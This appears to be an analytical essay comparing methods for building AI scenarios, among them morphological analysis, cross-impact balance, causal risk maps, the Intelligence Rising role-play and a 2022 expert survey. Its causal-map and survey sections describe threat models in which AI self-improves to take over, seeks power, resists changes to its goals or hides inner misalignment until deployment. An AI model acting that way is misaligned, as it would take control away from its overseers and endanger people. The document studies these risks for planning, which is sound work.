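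The 2026 edition keeps the general method. Besides separating job displacement from use, the office moved constraints such as limited computing power from the access factor to the capability factor, renamed some factors and rewrote the evidence behind all of them. Two extremes for each of six factors would give 64 combinations, but the office seems to have mostly revised its earlier scenarios instead of starting again. It names a predecessor for every 2026 scenario except Augmented Growth, which is the only new one of the five.

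Both editions score each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor:

| Scenario | Capability | Cooperation | Safety or security | Access | Use | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 set** | | | | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | – |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | – |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | – |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | – |
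| AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – |
| **2026 set** | | | | | | |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Many of the scores fall between the extremes, so the finished scenarios adapt the original combinations. The scores are also relative to what the office considers plausible by 2030. A 1 for capability in the 2026 set still means AI substantially more capable than that year's systems.

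No scenario in the 2023 set scores above 3 for cooperation. The Government Office for Science left out largely benign futures because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers difficult problems. That is defensible for a stress test, but it meant that departments could not use the set to test whether a policy would become unnecessary, or even get in the way, if countries cooperated well. Augmented Growth fills this gap, scoring 5 for both security and cooperation.

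The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It presents scenarios as a tool for deep uncertainty, which it says more data or calculated probabilities cannot resolve. That claim is too strong for some of these factors. A better reason for not estimating likelihoods is that, as the office says, the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the real future will mix elements of several or move from one to another. An exact set of six scores is only one of 15,625 combinations, so its probability would be tiny and of little use. A useful probability would have to cover all the futures that resemble a scenario closely enough, and someone would first have to decide where one scenario ends and the next begins.

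### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations treated each of its nine factors as a yes-or-no question about whether a development occurs:

- AI agents can reliably carry out well-defined tasks common in low-to-average-paying jobs.
- AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster.
- Guardrails on closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
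- Someone knows how to make AI systems share their developer's goals even when humans can no longer check the work, which the centre calls scalable alignment.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- The weights of a very large AI model are public.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other.
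- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI.

Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The centre discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and it describes four exclusions:

| Excluded combination | Main reason | Removed by this rule alone |
|---|---|---|
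| Alignment unsolved, AI research not automated | Less relevant | 128 |
| One developer a year ahead, narrow American lead, no agreement | Inconsistent | 64 |
| Public weights, inadequate guardrails | Less relevant | 128 |
| Escalating rivalry, AI research not automated | Implausible | 128 |

The rules overlap, so adding up the last column would count some combinations more than once. It is easier to count the combinations that remain. Two rules connect alignment, automated research and rivalry. They leave five of the eight combinations of these factors, including all four in which AI automates research and one in which it does not. Seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, American lead and agreement remain, as do three of the four combinations of public weights and guardrails. No rule affects AI agents, so both states of that factor remain. The total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

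Some of the listed combinations do not match the reasons given for them. The centre says its third rule leaves out futures with public models and no large-scale misuse, because it wanted to concentrate on futures in which people misuse powerful public models. But the rule excludes public weights with inadequate guardrails, a combination in which one would expect misuse. To match the explanation, it should exclude public weights with adequate guardrails. Even that would be imperfect, because the centre's guardrail factor covers closed models and biological design tools, and good guardrails on a closed model do not stop anyone from misusing a public one.

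The explanation of the second rule contradicts the centre's table. The table defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but the explanation describes it as *at least* a year. Under the explanation's definition, the combination would be consistent, since an American developer a year ahead of everyone would also be a year ahead of China. The exclusion makes sense only under the table's definition, and then only if the front-runner is American. A Chinese developer could be a year ahead of all its competitors without any agreement, in which case the American lead would be less than a year because there would be no American lead. The centre drops this future from the set without discussing whether it is plausible. The Government Office for Science, by contrast, warns in two of its scenarios that slower progress could make China or another adversary more likely to overtake the United States.

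Correcting either mistake would change which futures are included, but the total would stay at 210 because each rule would still remove one combination from its group. A reader who checked only the total would therefore miss both mistakes.

The alignment rule rests on the centre's argument that alignment matters less if AI has not automated AI research, because systems are then less likely to become highly capable. But if planners remove only the futures in which alignment is unsolved, alignment is already solved in every remaining future without automated research. The earlier grid of arrival dates and safety difficulty included a future in which safety is hard but researchers have time to work on it. The rule removes the closest equivalent, where a long research programme would help most. The centre probably meant only to stop distinguishing solved from unsolved alignment in futures without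 automated research. That would give the same number of combinations but leave open whether alignment is solved.

The rivalry rule depends on a political judgement. The centre thinks governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. The British team's Open Frontier scenario comes close to contradicting this. In it, AI progress slows and AI does not fully automate AI research, yet American and Chinese spheres of influence divide much of the world and state cyberwarfare drives escalation. The teams' definitions are not identical, so both could be right, but other experts might well have kept the combination that the rule excludes.

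Only two of the four rules, those against inconsistent and implausible combinations, concern what could happen. Applied alone, they would leave 336 combinations. The other two rules concern relevance and remove another 126, and the centre says that unlikelihood was not its reason for dropping the public-model futures. Which futures are relevant depends on the user. A regulator deciding whether to restrict public models would particularly want to see a future in which those models do little harm, because a restriction would then have the greatest downsides and the least benefit.

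### Grouping what remains

The centre used judgement to make a much larger cut, from 210 combinations to a readable set. It grouped the combinations around a few important situations and asked, for each group, whether changing another factor would alter the implications for decisions. It aimed for no more than ten narratives.

One group, for example, has automated AI research, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. By the same count, 24 of the 210 combinations fit this description. The centre considered whether public models or solved alignment would meaningfully change the story, and planned to merge such variations into other scenarios if they did not. This keeps the set short, but a government reading only the arms-race narrative might not realise that it covers futures both with and without solved alignment.

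The five final scenarios are called The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. Some of the endings did not come from counting combinations of factors. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, until some of the 20 outside experts it consulted suggested that it might instead produce a long standoff between several powers. The centre then wrote an ending for each outcome. In the war ending, China invades Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The centre had dropped a Chinese move on Taiwan from its original candidate factors as upstream, but it became important again once people started working through a sequence of events.

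The experts could also add developments missing from the original list, but only those they thought of. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep the exercise independent of commercial interests. Its British counterpart consulted industry as well as academics and officials, and either choice reduces the risk of some oversights but increases the risk of others.

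### Varying AI progress alone

The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by varying only how fast AI advances. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper describes capability in more detail than the other teams do, scoring nine abilities, from language to physical manipulation, on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. These scores allow almost two million combinations, but the main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at about their current relative rates, so only the overall pace varies. Eight variants relax this assumption. In one, AI gets better at mathematics and coding but cannot apply the improvement much more widely.

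The paper treats regulation, investment, public opinion and relations between states as influences on the speed of progress. Progress might stall because the technology reaches a limit, investors withdraw or the public resists. A finance ministry would respond very differently to a technical limit than to an investment crash, yet both belong to the same scenario.

The British set shows the value of a second factor. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but security measures contain most harms in one and struggle to do so in the other. An official planning cyber defences would need to know which to expect, and couldn't learn this from a scenario that specifies only slow progress. The OECD's detailed descriptions of capability are more useful when other planners combine them with their own factors.

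A set of scenarios built on one factor also depends heavily on where its extremes lie. In the OECD's stall scenario, the longest software task that AI completes half the time in 2030 would take a human expert about four hours. That was double the level when Hobbs and colleagues did their analysis, using evidence up to October 2025. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026, so by this measure AI had already passed the stall scenario's 2030 level in the month the OECD published its paper. The measure covers only software tasks, and the office warns against assuming equal autonomy in other work.

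### Choosing scenarios that differ

Planners usually judge scenarios one at a time, asking whether each is plausible, consistent, relevant and challenging. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists these criteria and adds that the scenarios in a set should differ structurally from one another, rather than being variations on one base case. Voting for the best individual scenarios does not guarantee this, because several popular ones may be similar.

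The British update shows how merging scenarios can reduce their variety. The Government Office for Science merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which became Take-Off, because the two overlapped. Both involved AI systems with the wrong goals, but one had widely accessible AI that relatively few people used, while the other had tightly held AI that people used everywhere. The differences between their five scores added up to 11 points, more than for any other pair in the 2023 set except Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI Disappoints. The office has since said that a safety score of 1 would suit Knife's Edge better than its original 4, which would still leave a difference of eight points.

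The merger removed the only scenario that combined very capable AI with limited use. The office acknowledges in the same edition that this combination is possible, for example if laws or organisations hold adoption back. In the new set, the highest capability also appears only with the lowest security and cooperation, so a department can test its plans against extremely capable AI only in a future where almost everything else has gone badly.

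Some loss of this kind is unavoidable with five scenarios. Suppose planners want every pair of extremes to appear at least once, so that high capability occurs somewhere with high security, somewhere with low security, and so on. Five scenarios can do this for at most four two-state factors. Six scenarios can do it for as many as ten:

1. In one scenario, set every factor to low.
2. For each factor, choose three of the other five scenarios and set it to high in those. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so up to ten factors can each have a different choice.
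3. Any two different choices share at least one scenario, in which both factors are high. Each choice also includes a scenario that the other lacks, in which one factor is high and the other low.

A sixth scenario is therefore more useful than it seems. In practice, the consistency check would rule out some of the pairs, and scenarios chosen this way might not be believable as stories. The design is perhaps most useful for finding which pairs are missing from a finished set.

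Abdelwahed and colleagues search for scenarios with a program that starts from a description of the present and a list of permitted events. It returns one scenario for every different outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events. They criticise morphological analysis for producing end states without the events that lead to them. In an example based on the 1973 oil crisis, an embargo requires the oil producers to act together. A consistency check would therefore reject the combination of "embargo" and "divided producers", even though the producers could impose an embargo, lift it and then fall out. AI scenarios have the same difficulty because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, progress could be rapid until 2027 and then stall.

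The researchers tested the program on wars between six countries, starting from conditions on 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight scenarios, which put five of the pairs at war. Those five included all three pairs that went to war by the start of 2026. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in 2021 would have been, because the researchers published their model after those wars had begun. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but missed the factory shutdowns of January 2024.

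## Judging how strongly the factors push on one another

Fast AI progress and an international agreement to restrict AI can exist in the same future, so a consistency check keeps that combination, but it may not last. If fast progress strongly encourages states to race, the agreement could collapse within a year. If the agreement caps developers' computing power, progress could slow instead. To know which is more likely, planners have to judge how strongly each factor influences the others. They can have experts score the influences, draw them as a map, or ask people to act them out.

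### Cross-impact balance

In cross-impact balance, experts score how strongly each state of a factor favours or hinders each state of the other factors. A simple rule then picks out the combinations of states that sustain themselves. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the method in 2001 and published a detailed account in 2006. Critics of earlier techniques of this kind, which go back to 1968, argued that expert judgements should not be the basis for complex calculations. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2009) presents his method as an improvement in this respect because its users only add and compare numbers.

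Scores usually run from −3, for a state that strongly hinders another, to +3, for one that strongly favours it. The effect of fast progress on rivalry gets a separate score from the effect of rivalry on fast progress. The analyst then takes one combination at a time and adds up the scores that each state receives from the other states in it. The combination sustains itself if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total. Ties are allowed. In symbols, a combination z must satisfy

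Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every factor j and every state l that j could take. Here zᵢ is the state of factor i in the combination, Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the score for the influence of state k of factor i on state l of factor j, and the sum covers all the factors other than j.

A hypothetical panel scores three factors: the pace of AI progress, whether a few developers or many are at the frontier, and relations between countries. Each row of the table shows how much one state of a factor favours each state of the other factors.

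| | Fast | Gradual | Concentrated | Spread | Rivalry | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | – | – | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Gradual progress** | – | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Concentrated development** | 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| **Spread development** | 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| **Rivalry** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| **Agreement** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The panel might think that fast progress favours rivalry because it makes a lead more valuable, and that concentrated development favours agreement because fewer companies have to comply. None of the scores is negative, but Weimer-Jehle proves that adding the same number to a state's scores for all the states of another factor leaves the results unchanged. For example, the results would be the same if the panel had said that fast progress favours rivalry by 1 and hinders agreement by 1.

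The combination of fast progress, concentrated development and agreement does not sustain itself. Concentrated development adds 1 point to fast progress, but agreement adds 2 to gradual progress, so progress is under pressure to slow. Fast progress adds 2 points to rivalry, while concentrated development adds only 1 to agreement, so the agreement is under pressure to collapse. The next table gives the totals for all eight combinations.

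| Combination | Fast v gradual | Concentrated v spread | Rivalry v agreement | Sustains itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, concentrated, rivalry | 3–0 | 2–0 | 2–1 | Yes |
| Fast, concentrated, agreement | 1–2 | 1–0 | 2–1 | No |
| Fast, spread, rivalry | 2–1 | 2–0 | 3–0 | No |
| Fast, spread, agreement | 0–3 | 1–0 | 3–0 | No |
| Gradual, concentrated, rivalry | 3–0 | 1–1 | 0–3 | No |
| Gradual, concentrated, agreement | 1–2 | 0–1 | 0–3 | No |
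| Gradual, spread, rivalry | 2–1 | 1–1 | 1–2 | No |
| Gradual, spread, agreement | 0–3 | 0–1 | 1–2 | Yes |

Only two combinations sustain themselves. One is a race among a few developers, in which rivalry and fast progress reinforce each other. The other is a world with slower progress, many developers and an agreement between states.

### What a treaty would do

Suppose the world is in the race and governments sign a treaty that holds whatever happens. Gradual progress now outscores fast progress by 2 to 1, so progress slows. Once it has slowed, nothing favours concentrated development any longer, and development spreads. As long as the treaty holds, the system settles in the slower world from any starting point. In this example, the treaty affects who develops AI only indirectly, by ending rivalry, which had favoured concentration, and by slowing progress, which favours spread. Experts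 could easily miss these indirect effects if they considered one pair of factors at a time.

The treaty has to be unbreakable only until progress has slowed. From then on, agreement outscores rivalry by 3 to 0, and it still leads by 2 to 1 after development has spread. But while progress is still fast, rivalry leads by 2 to 1, so a treaty that lapses too early brings the race back. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the treaty slows progress before fast progress destroys the treaty. The scores don't show which would happen first, because the two pressures are equally strong and the table doesn't include how quickly each one acts.

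Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for the order in which factors change. An analyst can change every factor that is out of balance at once, only the one most out of balance, or the fastest-reacting one first. The self-sustaining combinations are the same under every rule, but the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Suppose an ordinary, breakable agreement exists alongside fast progress and concentrated development. Changing every unbalanced factor at once produces an endless cycle in which progress slows just as the agreement collapses, then speeds up just as states agree again. The agreement survives if progress reacts first, but the race resumes if states react first.

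The result can also depend on a single score. Suppose enforcement is weak, so that agreement favours gradual progress by 1 instead of 2. The same two combinations still sustain themselves, so the list of results does not change. But after governments in the race sign the treaty, fast and gradual progress tie at 1 to 1, so progress can stay fast. A government that looked only at the list would not notice that the treaty was no longer enough to slow progress.

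Changing another score does alter the list. If gradual progress no longer favours spread development, a third combination becomes self-sustaining: gradual progress, concentrated development and agreement. A treaty signed during the race could then leave a few developers in control. Planners considering a treaty should therefore check which combinations are self-sustaining, and also enter the treaty in the table and vary the scores one at a time.

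### Larger tables and simulated experts

The example needed 24 scores, including the zeros. In general, n factors with k states each need k² × n(n − 1) scores. That is twice the number of pairs in a consistency check, because each pair needs a score in both directions. Fifteen factors with three states each need 1,890 scores.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model to fill in a table of this size for Germany's energy transition. The model played five experts, whose specialisms ranged from regulation to public behaviour. They were told to argue, avoid agreeing too quickly and finally reach a single answer on each item. Unlike most expert workshops, the exercise left a detailed record. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a critic can trace any score to the reasoning recorded for it.

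The simulated panel also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. A computer then drew new scores at random around the originals, varying them more where confidence was low, and followed the system in five-year steps from 2025 to 2050. Ross and Ross repeated this many times and measured how often a combination still sustained itself.

The same test works on a small scale for the AI example. Suppose the panel is unsure about two scores, so that fast progress might favour rivalry by 1, 2 or 3, and concentrated development might favour agreement by 0, 1 or 2. If all nine pairs of values are equally likely, the race sustains itself in eight of them, or about 89%, and fails to only when the first score is 1 and the second is 2. The 89% measures how well the conclusion withstands doubt about these two scores, and should not be read as the probability of a race.

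The study has not been peer reviewed, and it uses AI as a tool for scenario planning rather than as the subject. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the page of the institute where the method originated, lists energy, climate and sustainability as the method's typical fields. Planners could also use simulated experts to study AI risk, which would save considerable time. But five characters played by one model are likely to share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who reached their views separately. Ross and Ross suggest using different models for different experts, which would help somewhat, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

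### What the scores leave out

Adding scores assumes that each influence works the same way in all circumstances. But rivalry, for example, may speed up progress only when several developers are close to the frontier. A single score for rivalry's effect on progress cannot express this, although analysts can add a factor that represents both conditions together. Ross and Ross also point out that a combination can pass the numerical test without making a coherent story, and that the method does not model breaks in which the system starts to work differently. Transformative AI might well bring such a break. A panel that scores how governments react to AI today could be wrong about how they would react to AI that does most of their work.

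Focusing on combinations that last creates a further difficulty for studying risk. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are problematic for this purpose, because risk assessors usually want estimates that may be too high but never too low. In the AI example, the method discards the combination of fast progress, many developers and rivalry between states, because development would tend to concentrate. But that might take three years, and somebody could use a widely available system to cause a catastrophe in the second year. An analyst who assessed only the two surviving combinations would miss that danger. Cross-impact balance seems better suited to finding where a system might settle than to adding up the risks along the way.

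### Maps of cause and effect

A causal map shows influences as arrows between events or conditions, so a reader can trace the path from an early cause to a final harm. Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies use causal mapping to build on techniques such as scenario analysis, which in their view identify risks but neglect how those risks interact.

Researchers have drawn maps of this kind for AI for at least a decade. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combines fault trees with influence diagrams. Fault trees trace a disaster back to the events that could jointly produce it, and influence diagrams also include decisions that might prevent it. Clarke and colleagues mapped the wider debate about catastrophic AI risk in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), drawing on published work and discussions with experts. Convergence Analysis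 counts 26 factors in their map, each with smaller factors of its own.

One chain in the map starts with whether highly capable AI will be an agent, a system that pursues goals. An agent might try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed is a separate dispute. If it could, its capabilities might grow very quickly, which would make it easier for one system or a coalition to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The outcome then depends on the system's goals. Developers might give it the right goals in advance or build it so that people can correct it as they go. If they manage neither, the chain ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss.

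A planner who accepts this chain can assign a probability to each step. Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance that the system is an agent, a 40% chance of rapid self-improvement if it is an agent, a 50% chance that rapid improvement brings a decisive advantage, and a 30% chance that the system then has the wrong goals and nobody can correct them. The chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%.

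Halving any of the four numbers would halve the risk from this chain, but the map also includes a slower route, in which people lose control gradually without any system seizing power. Limits on self-improvement might do little to prevent this. Research into giving AI the right goals could reduce the risk from both routes, so it may be worth more than those limits even if both have the same effect on the first route. Convergence Analysis considers it an advantage of the map that a planner can represent a strategy as a change to one factor and follow its effect on the risk directly.

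Estimating how strongly the factors affect one another has proved harder than mapping which ones are connected. Clarke and colleagues describe software that accepts probability estimates, but the project treated collecting those estimates from experts as a separate task, and *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* asked readers for advice on how to proceed. For a demonstration, the team used an existing model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith spent months on that model, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, part of a thesis on automating such work.

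An arrow on the map means that information about one thing should change one's estimate of another, and some arrows do not represent causes. For example, the map includes analogies with human evolution, which may affect a forecaster's view of how quickly AI will advance but do not make it advance. A government could not reduce risk by acting on a factor of this kind.

### The problem of feedback

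Convergence Analysis objects that the map is fragile because it requires a lot of work to be right from the start. It also argues that a simple diagram is unlikely to capture complex, unprecedented dynamics, and adds that safety engineers have moved from chains of cause and effect towards complex systems theory.

In the earlier example of a race, fast progress encourages rivalry, and rivalry speeds up progress. Clarke and colleagues' map contains no loops, so it could include only one of these arrows. The usual solution is to draw each factor once per period, so that progress in 2027 influences rivalry in 2028, which influences progress in 2029. This works, but three factors over five periods already make 15 boxes, and somebody has to supply probabilities for every one.

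Other causal maps do include loops. Koessler and Schuett reproduce one in which ineffective regulation of AI reduces support for new regulation, and lower support would presumably make effective regulation harder to pass. Such a loop is a problem only when the analyst wants to calculate a probability, because an ordinary Bayesian network needs an order in which to work through the factors. The objection about feedback therefore applies to one type of map, and planners can avoid it by giving up the probabilities or adding more boxes.

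The objection about fragility is more serious. Users can replace a number they disagree with, but if they think an arrow is missing, they may have to rebuild much of the diagram. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that people dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the values that go into them, and a single map with adjustable numbers accommodates only disputes about the values.

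Some recent projects use smaller maps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a simple pathway from the source of each risk to the harm, then looks for measures that would interrupt it. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters to build simplified Bayesian networks of the forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk.

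Another project, AMTAIR, aims to make large maps easier to build. Its *Research Proposal* describes using language models to extract Bayesian networks from writing on AI safety and connecting them to live forecasts. If this worked, planners could produce a separate map for each author and see whether two authors disagreed about which factors affect which or only about the probabilities. Each map would still have any gaps that were in the author's argument.

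### Acting out the race

Anyone who draws an arrow from fast progress to rivalry, or gives it a score, has to guess how governments would react. In a role-play exercise, people play governments and companies and react to one another. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* on 43 games of a role-play exercise called Intelligence Rising, which they ran for a total of almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024.

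The players usually form four teams. Two represent the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years and runs as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, from recruiting researchers to blockading a port, and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep some of its choices secret.
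3. The facilitator works out the results of everyone's actions at the same time, using the teams' budgets and their military, diplomatic and cyber strength.
4. New AI capabilities bring new problems, which the players can try to solve.

The game can continue until somebody develops transformative AI, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "radically transformative AI". A roll of the dice then usually helps determine whether the AI is safe, and safety research improves the odds.

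Races were common in the games, and when research was public, the companies almost always competed to advance as quickly as possible. They often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves until the end. Each company tended to side with its own country. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI.

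In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to delay because of imminent safety concerns, but no team took it. Yet the games often went better when players had paused development earlier. Players agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement.

These results give a planner reasons to revisit the earlier scores. The imaginary panel gave agreement a score of 2 for favouring gradual progress, which was just enough for the treaty to end the race. If countries often cheat, a score of 1 may be more realistic, and progress can then stay fast. The panel also thought that concentrated development would favour agreement. The attacks on leaders suggest that this depends on where the developers are, because two leading companies in rival countries may have reason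 to negotiate, while two in the same country may frighten the other side into attacking. The planner would need to split concentrated development in two, according to whether the leading companies are in the same country or in rival ones.

Role-play can also reveal factors that nobody included. Theft of AI models and research secrets was one of the most common events in the games, and it could wipe out a lead in the final turn. In around a third of the more recent games, China seized chip factories in Taiwan, which slowed AI progress without stopping it. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires a guarantee that the losing side will keep its autonomy. Without one, a country that is falling behind may see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence. A factor with only the states "agreement" and "no agreement" would leave out that condition.

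### Why the games are weak evidence about states

The games are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would. Some findings follow partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that governments usually fell behind. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, though they say events have since made the pace look surprisingly accurate. A limited session may also encourage cheating, because players who can see the end approaching have little reason to fear retaliation, whereas a real government has to live with the consequences of breaking a treaty.

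The players were also very different from the people they represented. Groups in Britain played 21 of the games, groups in the United States played seven, and one group was in Singapore. No group was in China, although eight games were fully remote. The players tended to be young, educated and affluent, and many were more comfortable representing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. In the games, China was usually at least as careful about safety as the United States. This is mainly evidence of how British and American players imagine the Chinese government, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that a confident portrayal is accurate.

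The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the results of players' actions and helped write the paper. They often had to decide on the spot whether an unusual plan had worked. They also learned from one another's games, so their impressions are not independent. They filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote reports for clients on about a quarter. Much of the rest of the evidence is what they remembered, sometimes years later. The paper acknowledges these problems and calls for other teams to develop and run their own games.

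The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss than the game's other results, because they were probably unusually willing to delay. Many of them worked on AI risk or were training to. They still never delayed, which suggests that competition can override a real concern for safety, at least when competition is as intense as it was in the game. The designers had to assume that level of intensity, and competition between actual companies and governments may differ.

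A different design would give planners better evidence for their scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a type of policy game whose organisers vary the conditions to see how players' decisions change. Organisers could give half the groups a treaty with strict inspections and the other half a treaty with none, keep everything else the same and count how many teams cheat. The results would still come from players instead of governments, but the rules and facilitators would be less likely to explain any difference because both halves would share them.

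## The 2022 expert survey that produced four AI futures

In 2022 Kilian and colleagues tried a faster method than scoring how every factor affects every other or running dozens of games. They asked people who work on AI to rate each state of each factor separately, used statistics to decide which states belonged together, and wrote up the results as four scenarios. They never asked respondents how one factor would affect another, so the scenarios are not direct expert judgements about how AI might develop, although they look like them. The journal *Futures* published the study in August 2023.

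### Fourteen factors and two ratings

The study sorts its 14 factors into three groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Technological transitions | Capability, diffusion, takeoff, technical paradigm, accelerant, timeline |
| Society and technology | Race dynamics, dominant class of risk, main technical safety risk |
| Control | Technical safety methods, first developer, region of first development, international governance, safety governance among companies |

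Takeoff is the transition from roughly current AI to far more powerful systems. In a fast takeoff, a system at about human level makes itself superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Diffusion is how many developers have advanced AI when it arrives. An accelerant is anything that speeds up progress, such as a compute overhang, in which a new algorithm suddenly gets much better performance from existing computers.

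Each factor has three or four states. The race to develop AI, for instance, can take the form of cooperation, isolation, monopolisation by technology companies or an arms race between countries. The states can combine in 15,116,544 ways, which Kilian and colleagues reduced to a few scenarios using a variant of general morphological analysis.

Respondents rated how likely each state was and what impact it would have on society and security. The study collected 79 sets of likelihood ratings but only 42 of impact ratings. Kilian and colleagues think the impact questions put people off because they required more speculation and value judgements. They recruited from universities, AI companies' safety teams, organisations working on existential risk, a conference at Stanford and online forums, and they acknowledge a strong Western bias. *AI Alternative Futures* (2022), the call for respondents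 aimed at forum readers, said each short version of the survey should take less than five minutes.

The averages for three of the factors were as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high impact rating means a large potential for harm.

| State | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff** | | |
| Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Moderate and uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Moderate and competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
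| Fast | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| **Diffusion** | | |
| Decentralised (widely available) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Multipolar (leading companies in several countries) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Centralised (one laboratory or government programme) | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| **Timeline** | | |
| Under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Respondents saw more danger in AI that arrives sooner, advances faster and belongs to fewer developers. They also gave high ratings for impact (0.84) and likelihood (0.65) to influence-seeking, or power-seeking, in which AI systems acquire resources and resist changes to their goals.

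### The four futures

To turn these averages into scenarios, Kilian and colleagues paired each state with the states of other factors and scored every pair for impact and likelihood. They then used a computer to sort the pairs into four groups, assigned each state to the group where it scored highest and wrote a narrative for each group.

| Future | What happens | Advanced AI arrives | Main risk |
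|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, the big AI companies lose their lead, and independent innovators slowly develop a new kind of AI | After about 2062 | Misuse, mainly cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Western technology giants gain power at the expense of states, and AI changes faster than institutions can manage | 2042–2062 | Structural risk |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited AI agents spread across networks and become generally capable by working together | 2042–2062 | Misaligned goals in systems that nobody controls as a whole |
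| Emergence | During an arms race, a closely guarded programme in a non-Western state makes a sudden leap | Before 2042 | Power-seeking, with system failures and inner misalignment |

Inner misalignment means that during training a system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. The difference may stay hidden until deployment.

The study describes Emergence as somewhat unlikely but potentially the most harmful of the four scenarios, and Balancing Act as having the lowest impact. Kilian and colleagues thought that Accelerating Change and Shadow Intelligent Networks best fitted the direction of AI in 2022. Shadow Intelligent Networks draws on the researcher Eric Drexler's argument that general capability might come from many specialised AI services instead of one powerful agent.

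### Why the ratings are not probabilities

The ratings for the three timelines add up to 1.51, but the timelines' probabilities should add up to 1 because advanced AI can arrive for the first time only once.

One version of the likelihood form, *Instructions*, included a warning that many of the states overlapped. Overlap explains high totals for some factors, since an arms race and monopolisation can happen together, but it explains little of the total for the timelines. The study's appendix defines one period as ending in 2040 and the next as beginning in 2035, but those five shared years can hardly account for the extra 51 percentage points.

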